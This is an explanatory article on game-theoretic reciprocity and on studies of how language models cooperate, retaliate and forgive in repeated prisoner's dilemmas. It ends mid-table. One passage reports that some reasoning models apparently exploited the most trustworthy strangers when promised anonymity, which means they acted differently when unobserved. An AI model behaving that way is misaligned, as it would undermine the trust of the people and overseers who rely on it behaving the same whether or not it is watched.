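# Reciprocity in Language Models: What They Understand and Whether Training on Social Norms Improves Cooperation

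## What are reciprocity, retaliation and forgiveness, and what would it mean for a model to understand them?

Reciprocity is the practice of answering help with help and harm with harm. It is also a social norm, a shared rule about what people ought to do. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed in 1960 that almost every society endorses some form of it. The encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of* summarises Gouldner's version as a rule that people should help, and not injure, those who have helped them, with exceptions only for a few people, such as the very young, the sick and the old.

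That version doesn't specify how to respond to someone who has done harm. Retaliation means harming them back, while forgiveness means cooperating with them again despite the harm. Workable forms of reciprocity usually combine the two, and much of the theory is about how much of each to use.

Biologists call it direct reciprocity when you treat someone according to how they have treated you, and indirect reciprocity when you treat them according to how they have treated others, which you know from their reputation.

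Researchers are asking whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned this norm well enough to act on it, and whether further training can make them cooperate better without making them easy to exploit. Most of the tests use one game from economics and biology.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. The usual payoffs are these, with the standard letter for each:

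| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| You defect | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

You earn more by defecting whatever your partner does: 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, or 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Your partner faces the same payoffs, so if you both follow this reasoning, you each get 1 when you could have had 3 by cooperating.

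When the game is repeated, a partner can respond to what you did. As *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts, the biologist Robert Trivers saw that the game describes two would-be reciprocators, and that they need a high probability of meeting again. Game theorists express this as a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another one follows. At 0.7, a game lasts 3.3 rounds on average. Cooperation is also easier when nobody knows which round is the last. If players know, they do better by defecting in that round, because their partner can't respond.

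A strategy is a rule for choosing each move from what has happened so far. Five of them come up constantly:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move.
- Generous tit-for-tat: the same, except that it lets some defections pass, at a fixed probability.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever.

Tit-for-tat became famous after winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that a partner can't keep exploiting tit-for-tat because it defects until the partner cooperates again, and in that round the partner gives back the extra income from the first defection. But in a rerun of Axelrod's tournament two decades later, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's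 *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. How well a strategy does depends on who else is playing, so there is no single correct way to reciprocate that we can use to grade a language model.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose your partner plays tit-for-tat and the game has a 0.7 probability of continuing after each round. Each round then counts for 0.7 as much as the one before it. Your partner's next move depends only on your last move, so only three plans are worth comparing.

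| Your plan | Your payoffs, round by round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every time | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 9.8 |
| Defect every time | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + 0.7 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 7.3 |

Cooperation earns the most, but a player who alternates gives up only about 2% of the possible earnings. When an experimenter reports that a model played "suboptimally" in a game this short, the model may therefore have lost very little.

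For any continuation probability w, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w) and steady defection is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both by (1 − w) shows that cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or w ≥ 1/2. Alternation is worth 5/(1 − w²), and cooperation is worth at least as much when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3.

A quicker way to get the 2/3 is to consider a single defection. Defecting once against tit-for-tat gains you 2 points now (5 instead of 3). If you then go back to cooperating, you lose 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3), which takes place with probability w. So defecting lowers your expected score when 3w is more than 2, or w is more than 2/3.

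Between the two thresholds, tit-for-tat deters permanent defection but not occasional defection. At w = 0.6, steady cooperation earns 7.5 against it and steady defection earns 6.5, but alternating between the two earns about 7.8. Grim trigger deters both kinds of defection as soon as w reaches 1/2, because it never cooperates again after a defection, so its harsher threat supports cooperation in shorter games. The always-cooperate strategy deters no defection, so a steady defector playing against it at w = 0.7 earns 16.7.

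The gap between 1/2 and 2/3 comes from this game's payoffs. A defector and a cooperator together earn 5 in a round (5 + 0), which is more than the sum of the reward and the punishment (3 + 1 = 4). In games where those two sums are equal, which theorists call additive, the thresholds coincide. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) uses this property for additive games that repeat forever. In those games, if your partner looks only at your last move, you can do as well as possible by picking one action and sticking to it.

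### Why forgiveness matters

All of this assumed that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the victim copies the defection, while the player who made the mistake copies the victim's earlier move and cooperates. They keep taking turns retaliating, so each alternates between earning 5 and 0 and averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

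Another error may restore cooperation, or it may lead both players to defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that over a very long game with errors at any rate below one half, the two players average the same payoff as two players who choose by coin flip, which is (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 2.25. Rarer errors slow the decline to this average but don't prevent it.

Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection, but too much generosity lets a partner gain by defecting. Let q be the probability of forgiving a defection in an endless game where errors are rare. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 from the defection, but loses 3 if you retaliate, which happens with probability 1 − q. The defection brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A partner who always defects gets 5 when you forgive and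 1 when you don't, an average of 1 + 4q. This is no better than the 3 from cooperating as long as q is at most 1/2. Both conditions must hold, so the limit is 1/3.

Molander published the general formula in 1985:

q = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give an equivalent version and the same 1/3 for these payoffs. (The Stanford entry prints 25%, which is a slip: its own formula gives 1/3.)

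The 1/3 limit holds only for an endless game. When the game may stop, the retaliation may never come, and with continuation probability w the condition becomes 3w(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1 − 2/(3w). At w = 0.9 that allows forgiving about 26% of defections, and at w = 0.7 about 5%. At w = 2/3, the tit-for-tat threshold, it allows none. A model that forgives a third of all defections is therefore playing sensibly in a very long game but is easy to exploit in a game of three or four rounds, so a forgiveness rate is hard to interpret without the continuation probability.

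In very noisy games, where nearly half of all moves are errors, a partner's moves carry almost no information about its intentions. The partner is effectively playing at random, and the best reply is to defect.

### Describing a player with two numbers

A reactive strategy depends only on the partner's last move. Apart from the opening move, two numbers describe it completely: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Always cooperate is (1, 1), always defect is (0, 0), and tit-for-tat is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat, at the limit for an endless game with these payoffs, is (1, 1/3).

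Forgiveness is q. Reciprocity is p − q, or how much more likely the player is to cooperate after good treatment than after bad. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call this difference the "degree of reciprocity". They also use "reciprocity" for p alone, but on that measure a player who always cooperates would count as perfectly reciprocal. The difference is zero both for that player and for one who always defects, which seems right, since neither responds to what the partner does.

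This is why a plain cooperation rate is a poor measure of reciprocity. A player who cooperates after 90% of a partner's cooperative moves and 80% of the partner's defections will look very cooperative in almost any summary, but its reciprocity is only 0.1. The partner earns 4.2 a round by always defecting against this player, compared with 2.7 by always cooperating.

Wolfe and Plotkin show what the difference does for the person on the other side. In their version of the game, cooperating costs you c and gives your partner b. Each extra act of cooperation on your part raises your partner's long-run cooperation by the partner's degree of reciprocity, r, and so brings back b times r. Cooperating with that partner pays when r is greater than c/b. (On a network of fixed neighbours, the number of neighbours matters too.)

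It is less certain whether self-interested players will come to adopt such strategies. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe an experiment by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which 100 reactive strategies competed under the payoffs above, and higher-scoring strategies grew more common. The near-defectors took over first. Once they had no one left to exploit, a strategy very close to tit-for-tat spread at their expense. The strategy nearest (1, 1/3) then replaced it and all the others. But this depended on the starting mix including a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In most runs without one, the population ended up defecting permanently.

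Each of Wolfe and Plotkin's 2,500 simulated players keeps adjusting its p and q in whatever direction raises its own payoff, rather than copying other players. The population ended up always defecting when all the players learned at the same speed, but settled near generous tit-for-tat when their speeds varied.

The two numbers can't describe every strategy. Grim trigger doesn't fit, because its response to a cooperative move depends on whether the partner has ever defected. Strategies that depend on the player's own last move don't fit either. You also can't estimate q unless the partner sometimes defects. Against a partner who always cooperates, every strategy on the list except always defect produces the same play.

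### How a language model gets into the game

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The objective is simple, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can infer little from it about how a model meets it. Some of what a model learns is word statistics, and some is much more structured.

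After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human preferences, an automatic check on a maths answer, or the payoffs of a game. Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning to get the model to write out long reasoning before it answers.

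An experimenter can have a model play the prisoner's dilemma by describing the game in a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt typically contains the rules, the payoffs, both players' earlier moves and a request for the next move. A program reads the model's answer, adds both players' new moves to the history and sends the model the longer prompt for the next round.

The model's weights normally stay fixed throughout the game, so a model that "adapts" to its partner is responding to a longer prompt, not learning through training. The wording of the prompt matters because the prompt is the model's only access to the game. Because the same prompt can produce different moves on different tries, estimating p and q takes many repetitions.

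### Three senses of "understanding"

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that "understanding" has no agreed definition. One account it discusses, by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, ties understanding to causal knowledge about concepts, which they take to be internal mental models of the world and of oneself. Someone with a stricter or looser account could reach the opposite verdict from the same game record. Three narrower questions are more useful: can the model state the norm, does it act on it, and does it have internal states about it that shape what it does?

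**Stating the norm.** Whether a model can state a norm is easy to test by asking it to define tit-for-tat, or to say what a fair person would do after a betrayal, and marking the answer. A correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a human student, because people who can define a concept can usually use it, and this is less certain for models.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from game theory, literary technique and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. The models were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether a given example fitted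 the concept, a score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing.

These percentages are averages across all three subjects. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have long been superseded, so I would not assume the same figures apply to current systems.

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways, but a model may misunderstand in ways that no exam writer thought of. A lot has also been written about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defines tit-for-tat well may be doing little more than recalling text.

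**Acting on the norm** is close to what *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls functional understanding, "the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks". The paper distinguishes this from human-like, embodied understanding, which we can't confirm or rule out from a record of a model's moves.

Evidence that a model understands reciprocity, retaliation and forgiveness has to come from how it plays. Its partner must defect at some point and later return to cooperation, or there is no retaliation or forgiveness to observe. The experimenter should also change the payoffs and the names of the moves, since a model that has only recognised a famous game may play badly when those details differ.

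Changing the continuation probability, w, separates self-interest from commitment to the norm of reciprocity. At w = 0.9, a self-interested player and one committed to the norm will both cooperate with tit-for-tat. At w = 0.3, defecting gives a higher payoff, so the self-interested player should stop cooperating. A player who still returns cooperation for cooperation is following something other than its payoff, whether a norm or a habit.

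**Having internal states that shape the action.** As a model processes text, it computes many numbers, called activations, which researchers can read and alter. Suppose they find a pattern in the activations that appears when the model's partner has just defected. Beckmann and Queloz describe what else must be true for the pattern to count as being *about* defection.

They illustrate this with a pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The pattern responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it (sensitivity), and it reached its strongest levels only for that bridge (specificity). When the researchers set the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This step, called steering, showed that the pattern affects the output rather than merely accompanying it.

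For reciprocity, the pattern should appear whether the prompt describes the partner as having "defected", "chosen B" or "kept the money". It should stay weak when the model itself defected, or when the word "defected" occurs only in the rules. Strengthening the pattern after a friendly round should make the model retaliate, and suppressing it after a betrayal should make the model cooperate.

Many studies stop before the steering step, which matters most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that being able to read information from a model's activations does not establish that the model uses it. The paper cites one study that did include steering, in which Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found a representation of the board inside it, and changed the model's behaviour by altering that representation.

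Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt. Beckmann and Queloz expect the same model to have both structured mechanisms and shallow shortcuts, so a model that tracks betrayal properly in a plainly worded game may use a shortcut when the wording changes.

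## Do models adjust to how a partner treats them?

Most models tested respond to a partner's behaviour, but some respond strongly and others hardly at all. Small changes to the prompt can also make the same model play very differently. The first evidence dates from 2023 and comes from models that developers have since replaced several times.

### Early findings

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, 2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play two-player games with a fixed number of rounds, against each other and against simple human-like strategies. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 added human players. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and less well in games that require coordination.

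After a single defection by its partner, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). This unforgiving strategy is called grim trigger, and its payoff depends on the partner. If the partner always cooperates, permanent defection earns 5 points a round. But if the partner plays tit-for-tat and defects by mistake in the first of ten rounds, a grim player earns 13 points over the game, while a player who ignores the mistake earns 27. So a model can have a good average score and still be bad at restoring cooperation.

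Games of a few rounds may be too short for a model to work out what its partner is doing. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) therefore used games of 100 rounds and repeated each one 100 times. The models were GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The opponent cooperated at random, with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners who cooperated 40% of the time or less. It began cooperating quite abruptly when the partner's rate reached 60 to 70%, and it did not retaliate against most defections when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds with hostile partners and did not fully cooperate even with a partner who never defected. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with any partner who ever defected,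 but nearly always cooperated with one who never did.

A random partner doesn't react to anything you do, so defecting every time scores the most points. Against a partner who cooperates 80% of the time, constant defection scores 4.2 points a round under the usual payoffs and constant cooperation scores 2.4. Llama 2's cooperation with cooperative partners therefore can't come from calculating that cooperation scores higher. It looks more like a norm, or a habit of matching how cooperative the partner is overall. Llama 3 came closer to maximising its score. None of the three models, in any condition, combined the behaviours that made tit-for-tat successful: rarely defecting first, retaliating quickly and returning to cooperation afterwards.

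A model that resumes cooperating with a defector may look forgiving when it has only lost track of the game. While choosing their prompt, Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2 play a partner who always defected. When the prompt contained the full history of the game, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within five to ten rounds, then gradually started again, and by round 50 it was cooperating every time. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The full history probably made the prompt too long for Llama 2 to follow. The researchers had quizzed the models on the rules, past moves and scores, and most answers were 80 to 100% accurate, so a model can pass a comprehension test and still fail in this way.

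### Generous and extortionate partners

Testing whether a model can tell a fair partner from an unfair one requires partners that respond to it. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) used four such partners in *SODE*, taken from an earlier experiment with human players. They tested five small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and two instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-3-12b-it).

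The partners were programs playing zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Such a strategy fixes a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortionate version keeps the larger share of any gain above the payoff for mutual defection, while a generous version bears the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation.

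The strong extortioner, for example, defects in the first round. After that, it cooperates 69% of the time if both players cooperated in the previous round, 54% of the time if it defected while the model cooperated, and never if the model defected. The strongly generous partner cooperates in the first round and always cooperates after the model does. After the model defects, the partner still cooperates 18% of the time if it cooperated in that round and 36% of the time if it also defected.

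The published probabilities are enough to calculate what a model would earn from each partner, on average, over the 30 rounds of a game:

| Partner | Points per round if the model always cooperates | Points per round if the model always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Mild extortion | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Mild generosity | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Strong generosity | 3.0 | 2.3 |

A player earns more by always cooperating than by always defecting against all four partners. This is true even against the strong extortioner, which collects about 3.8 points a round when the player always cooperates.

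Each model played 50 games against each partner. The prompt stated the exact number of rounds and set the goal of maximising the total score. Jung and colleagues calculated two measures. The regime gap is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The drop after betrayal is its cooperation rate after a round in which both players cooperated, minus its rate after a round in which it cooperated and the partner defected. A tit-for-tat player has a drop of 1, and a player who always cooperates scores 0 on both measures.

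| Model | Regime gap | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| *Average, reasoning models* | *+0.29* | *+0.49* |
| Gemma | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| *Average, instruction-tuned models* | *−0.03* | *−0.07* |

On average, the reasoning models adjusted to their partners and the instruction-tuned models did not. But Olmo, a reasoning model, scored lower on both measures than Gemma, an instruction-tuned one. The groups contain only three and two models, and Qwen and DeepSeek account for nearly all of the difference between them. Llama did the opposite of reciprocating. It cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, and more with extortioners than with generous partners.

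Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and easy to exploit. An extortioner does score very well against a partner who keeps cooperating, but a player who cared only about its own score would also keep cooperating, and its regime gap would be close to zero. A large gap shows a willingness to punish unfairness at one's own expense. The reasoning models punished extortioners this way, and those games ended near mutual defection, with each side earning about 1 point a round. Llama wasn't maximising its score either, since it cooperated less with the generous partners, who reward cooperation best.

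### A one-sentence reminder

Qwen's written reasoning often compared only the payoffs of the current round, where defecting always gives the higher payoff. So Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt reminding it that the choice with the best immediate payoff may not give the highest total over the whole game. Qwen's regime gap rose from +0.53 to +0.80, while its drop after betrayal stayed at about 0.9. With the reminder, Qwen cooperated more steadily with generous partners, and its cooperation with them stayed high throughout the game. Its cooperation with extortioners collapsed quickly with or without the reminder.

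In the paper's summary table, the +0.80 is Qwen's result alone, but it appears in a row for "reasoning" models, directly below their average of +0.29. This makes it look as if the reminder nearly tripled the gap for the whole group. The row for instruction-tuned models has the same problem. It contains only Llama, whose gap barely changed with the reminder, from −0.12 to −0.10, but it appears below the group's average of −0.03, so the reminder seems to have made things worse.

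The reminder gave Qwen no new facts about the game, since the original prompt already contained the number of rounds and the goal of a high total. Qwen could already play more reciprocally, and a change of emphasis was enough to make it do so. Its original score therefore partly reflected the prompt's emphasis.

### Strangers and groups

In *SODE*, the model also played single rounds against strangers. The prompt included the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and a short list of recent moves. Each past cooperation added 1 to the score and each defection subtracted 1.

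Both groups of models cooperated more with strangers who had a good reputation (+3 or above) than with strangers who had a bad one (−3 or below). The difference was 53 percentage points for the reasoning models and 37 for the instruction-tuned ones. Defection always earns more in a single round, whatever the stranger's reputation, so the models were not simply maximising their points.

The instruction-tuned models' 37 points are surprising because the same models showed almost no direct reciprocity over 30 rounds. They can evidently treat good and bad partners differently when the prompt supplies a score. They may reciprocate less in the longer games because they have trouble judging a partner from two long rows of Cs and Ds, although the study doesn't test this.

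Half the trials included a notice that the model's choice would go on its public record, and the other half promised anonymity. The public notice raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the instruction-tuned ones. When promised anonymity, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect +5 reputation than against those with +4, which could mean they exploited the most trustworthy partners when nobody would find out. With no reputation information, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%, but the trial set contained only ten such cases.

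In the last part of the study, five copies of one model formed a society. Every pair played ten rounds, then all the pairs played again, and no player could recognise a partner from an earlier game. In some societies, two of the five copies were instructed to be "resilient cooperators", which treat an occasional defection as a mistake, retaliate briefly and then try cooperating again. The aim was to see how these two would affect the other three, which had no special instructions.

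In societies that included resilient cooperators, the uninstructed reasoning models cooperated 9 points more than in societies without them, and first defected 0.6 rounds later. The uninstructed instruction-tuned models cooperated 10 points less and first defected 1.4 rounds sooner. By model, the changes in cooperation were +14 for Qwen, +12 for DeepSeek, +1 for Olmo, −9 for Gemma and about −12 for Llama. Gemma and Llama may have taken advantage of partners who forgave them. The resilient cooperators also cooperated less in these mixed societies than in societies made up only of resilient cooperators, by 4 points for Qwen and 24 for Gemma.

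The models' stated reasons were a poor guide to how they responded to a partner's treatment. In societies without resilient cooperators, Gemma's explanations contained over five times as many words like "trust" and "mutual" as words like "betray" and "exploit", yet it treated generous and extortionate partners almost the same.

### Larger and newer models

The models in *SODE* are very small by current standards. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including several released in 2026. His cooperation games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts labeled the moves with neutral letters and gave the number of rounds, usually ten.

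From the results, he calculated p, the chance that a model cooperated after its partner cooperated, and q, the chance that it cooperated after its partner defected. The last column gives the difference between p and q, which measures reciprocity.

| Model | p | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
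| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

The larger Claude and Gemini models reciprocate strongly, and the models at the top of the table rarely forgive. Claude Opus 4.6 forgives a defection 4.5% of the time. In a ten-round game against a partner who always defects, it would have nine chances to forgive, and it would do so at least once in only about a third of these games.

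Affonso calls the Claude models "strict reciprocators" and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", because the Gemini models forgive fewer than 3% of defections. The "grudge-holder" label is hard to defend, because a perfect tit-for-tat player forgives no defections either, yet it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. The paper also counts GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, though it forgives only 1.5% of defections. A grudge would show up as a low p, because a player with a grudge keeps defecting after its partner has returned to cooperation. The Gemini models do have a lower p than the Claude models, but one reason is that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the final round.

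Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so cooperating in it brings no later benefit. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, compared with the usual 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments. Claude's behavior could reflect a commitment to the norm of returning cooperation or a failure to account for the game's end, and Affonso acknowledges that his experiment can't separate the two.

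His overall cooperation rates, which range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, are less useful. Nine of the larger models played only scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination, while the other sixteen also played each other. A conditional cooperator's rate depends on its opponents, so the two sets of rates aren't strictly comparable.

Cooperation rates can differ widely between one company's models, so it is unwise to generalise about them as a group. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative researchers say* reported on an earlier study in which OpenAI's models were the trusting ones. In Affonso's data, however, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time, GPT-5 Nano almost never, and the larger and newer GPT-5.4 48% of the time.

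Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used a more direct method. Instead of letting games run, they described the previous round to the model and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. The options were "L" and "R", and the prompt didn't mention cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41 of 50 tries. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differed in what they did after a betrayal:

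- Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when it had just cooperated and its partner had defected. In every other case it cooperated, even after mutual defection.
- GPT-4o played grim trigger.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro never cooperated after being exploited, but cooperated in 21 of 50 tries after mutual defection.
- GPT-5 behaved much like Claude, except that after exploiting its partner it cooperated only about half the time.
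- Llama 3.3 70B forgave 13 of 50 betrayals, or 26%, which is below the one-third limit for an endless game.

Claude's rule restores cooperation quickly but has a small flaw. A partner who always defects against it earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as cooperating would earn. If the game might end early, the defector earns slightly more on average than a cooperator would, because the 5s come first.

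Pal and colleagues also varied the chance of another round from 0.99 down to 0.5, which helps distinguish self-interest from following a norm. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less as that chance fell, as a self-interested player should. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't change its strategy at all, and it responded to the cost of cooperating only when that cost equalled the whole benefit. When the models were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while the other four models cooperated to the end.

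Models can also write reciprocal strategies in advance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines strategies that models produced when asked for a cooperative, neutral or aggressive attitude. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated 100% of the time with each other and 3% of the time with its aggressive ones. The figures were 99% and 30% for Claude 4.6, and 100% and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every pairing of cooperative and aggressive strategies, the two sides cooperated at almost the same rate, as you'd expect if they were largely copying each other.

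Other recent tests reveal less about reciprocity. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that models matched the best of 240 classical strategies in a tournament, but many kinds of play can earn a good score. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave characters to four small open models, including one from the Gemma 4 family, for 15-round games against GPT-4.1 mini. About 74% of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. Two of the models cooperated throughout most of their games, so they had few betrayals to respond to.

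No repeated-game test of GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 series appears to have been published, so it isn't publicly known whether those models reciprocate as Claude Opus 4.6 does, defect as GPT-5 Nano does, or do something else.

### Is it the norm or the wording?

Llama 3.3 70B behaved very differently in the two larger studies. In the experiments of Pal and colleagues, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation and usually retaliated after a betrayal. Affonso found that it rarely cooperated, and did so more often after a defection than after cooperation. Both studies used neutral labels for the moves, but they differed in other ways, such as the mix of games, the randomness setting and how the model had to answer. It isn't clear which of these differences matters, but a stable trait of the model should have appeared in both studies.

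The main objection to this research is that a study's results may reflect its prompt rather than how the model tends to treat a partner. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 roles such as "altruistic" and "selfish" to see whether it could act them out in tit-for-tat scenarios. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, put the same games inside different stories and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially cooperative when the story was about sharing among friends. But people also treat friends differently from business rivals, so a change of story might reasonably change how anyone plays. A harder test is to change a detail of the prompt that shouldn't affect play at all.

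Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, did this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They kept the game fixed and told the model in every condition that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, but they wrote this description as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each version 30 times.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

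When two copies of a model play each other, the game can exaggerate a small change. If both play tit-for-tat, a different opening move is enough to alter every later round. The follow-up paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), confirms that interaction between models amplifies some effects of wording and dampens others.

But the audit also includes games against fixed partners, where this can't happen. Against a partner who always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 more points per round with the table than with the prose. Cooperating every time earns 3 points per round in that game and defecting every time earns 5, so 2 points is the largest difference possible. GPT-5.2 therefore cooperated in essentially every round with the prose description and defected in essentially every round with the table.

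Two other changes had weaker effects. Describing the moves in moral terms, as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", raised cooperation. Changing how the prompt displayed the game's history made little difference, usually less than 10 points.

The instruction to maximise payoff may help explain why GPT-5.2 was so unstable. Pal and colleagues found that adding one sentence about maximising one's own points made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost constantly. "Maximise your payoff" can mean winning each round or doing well over the whole game, and in a repeated game these goals call for opposite choices. If a model could follow either meaning, something as trivial as a table might determine which one it follows. Qwen's response to its one-sentence reminder also fits this explanation.

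The other half of the objection is that models may be remembering a famous game. Researchers usually try to prevent this by renaming the moves. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, calls them "blue" and "yellow", though *SODE* kept the letters C and D. But renaming the moves doesn't change the payoffs, and a model could still recognise the game from 5, 3, 1 and 0.

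Changing the payoffs is a better way to check whether a model is reciting. When Pal and colleagues lowered the payoff for cooperating, GPT-5 switched from cooperating readily to nearly always defecting, which is hard to explain as recitation.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. In game theory, this leaves the best strategy unchanged, just as switching from pounds to pence would. Five models played 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves, in five languages. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and presented the payoffs as penalties.

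| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

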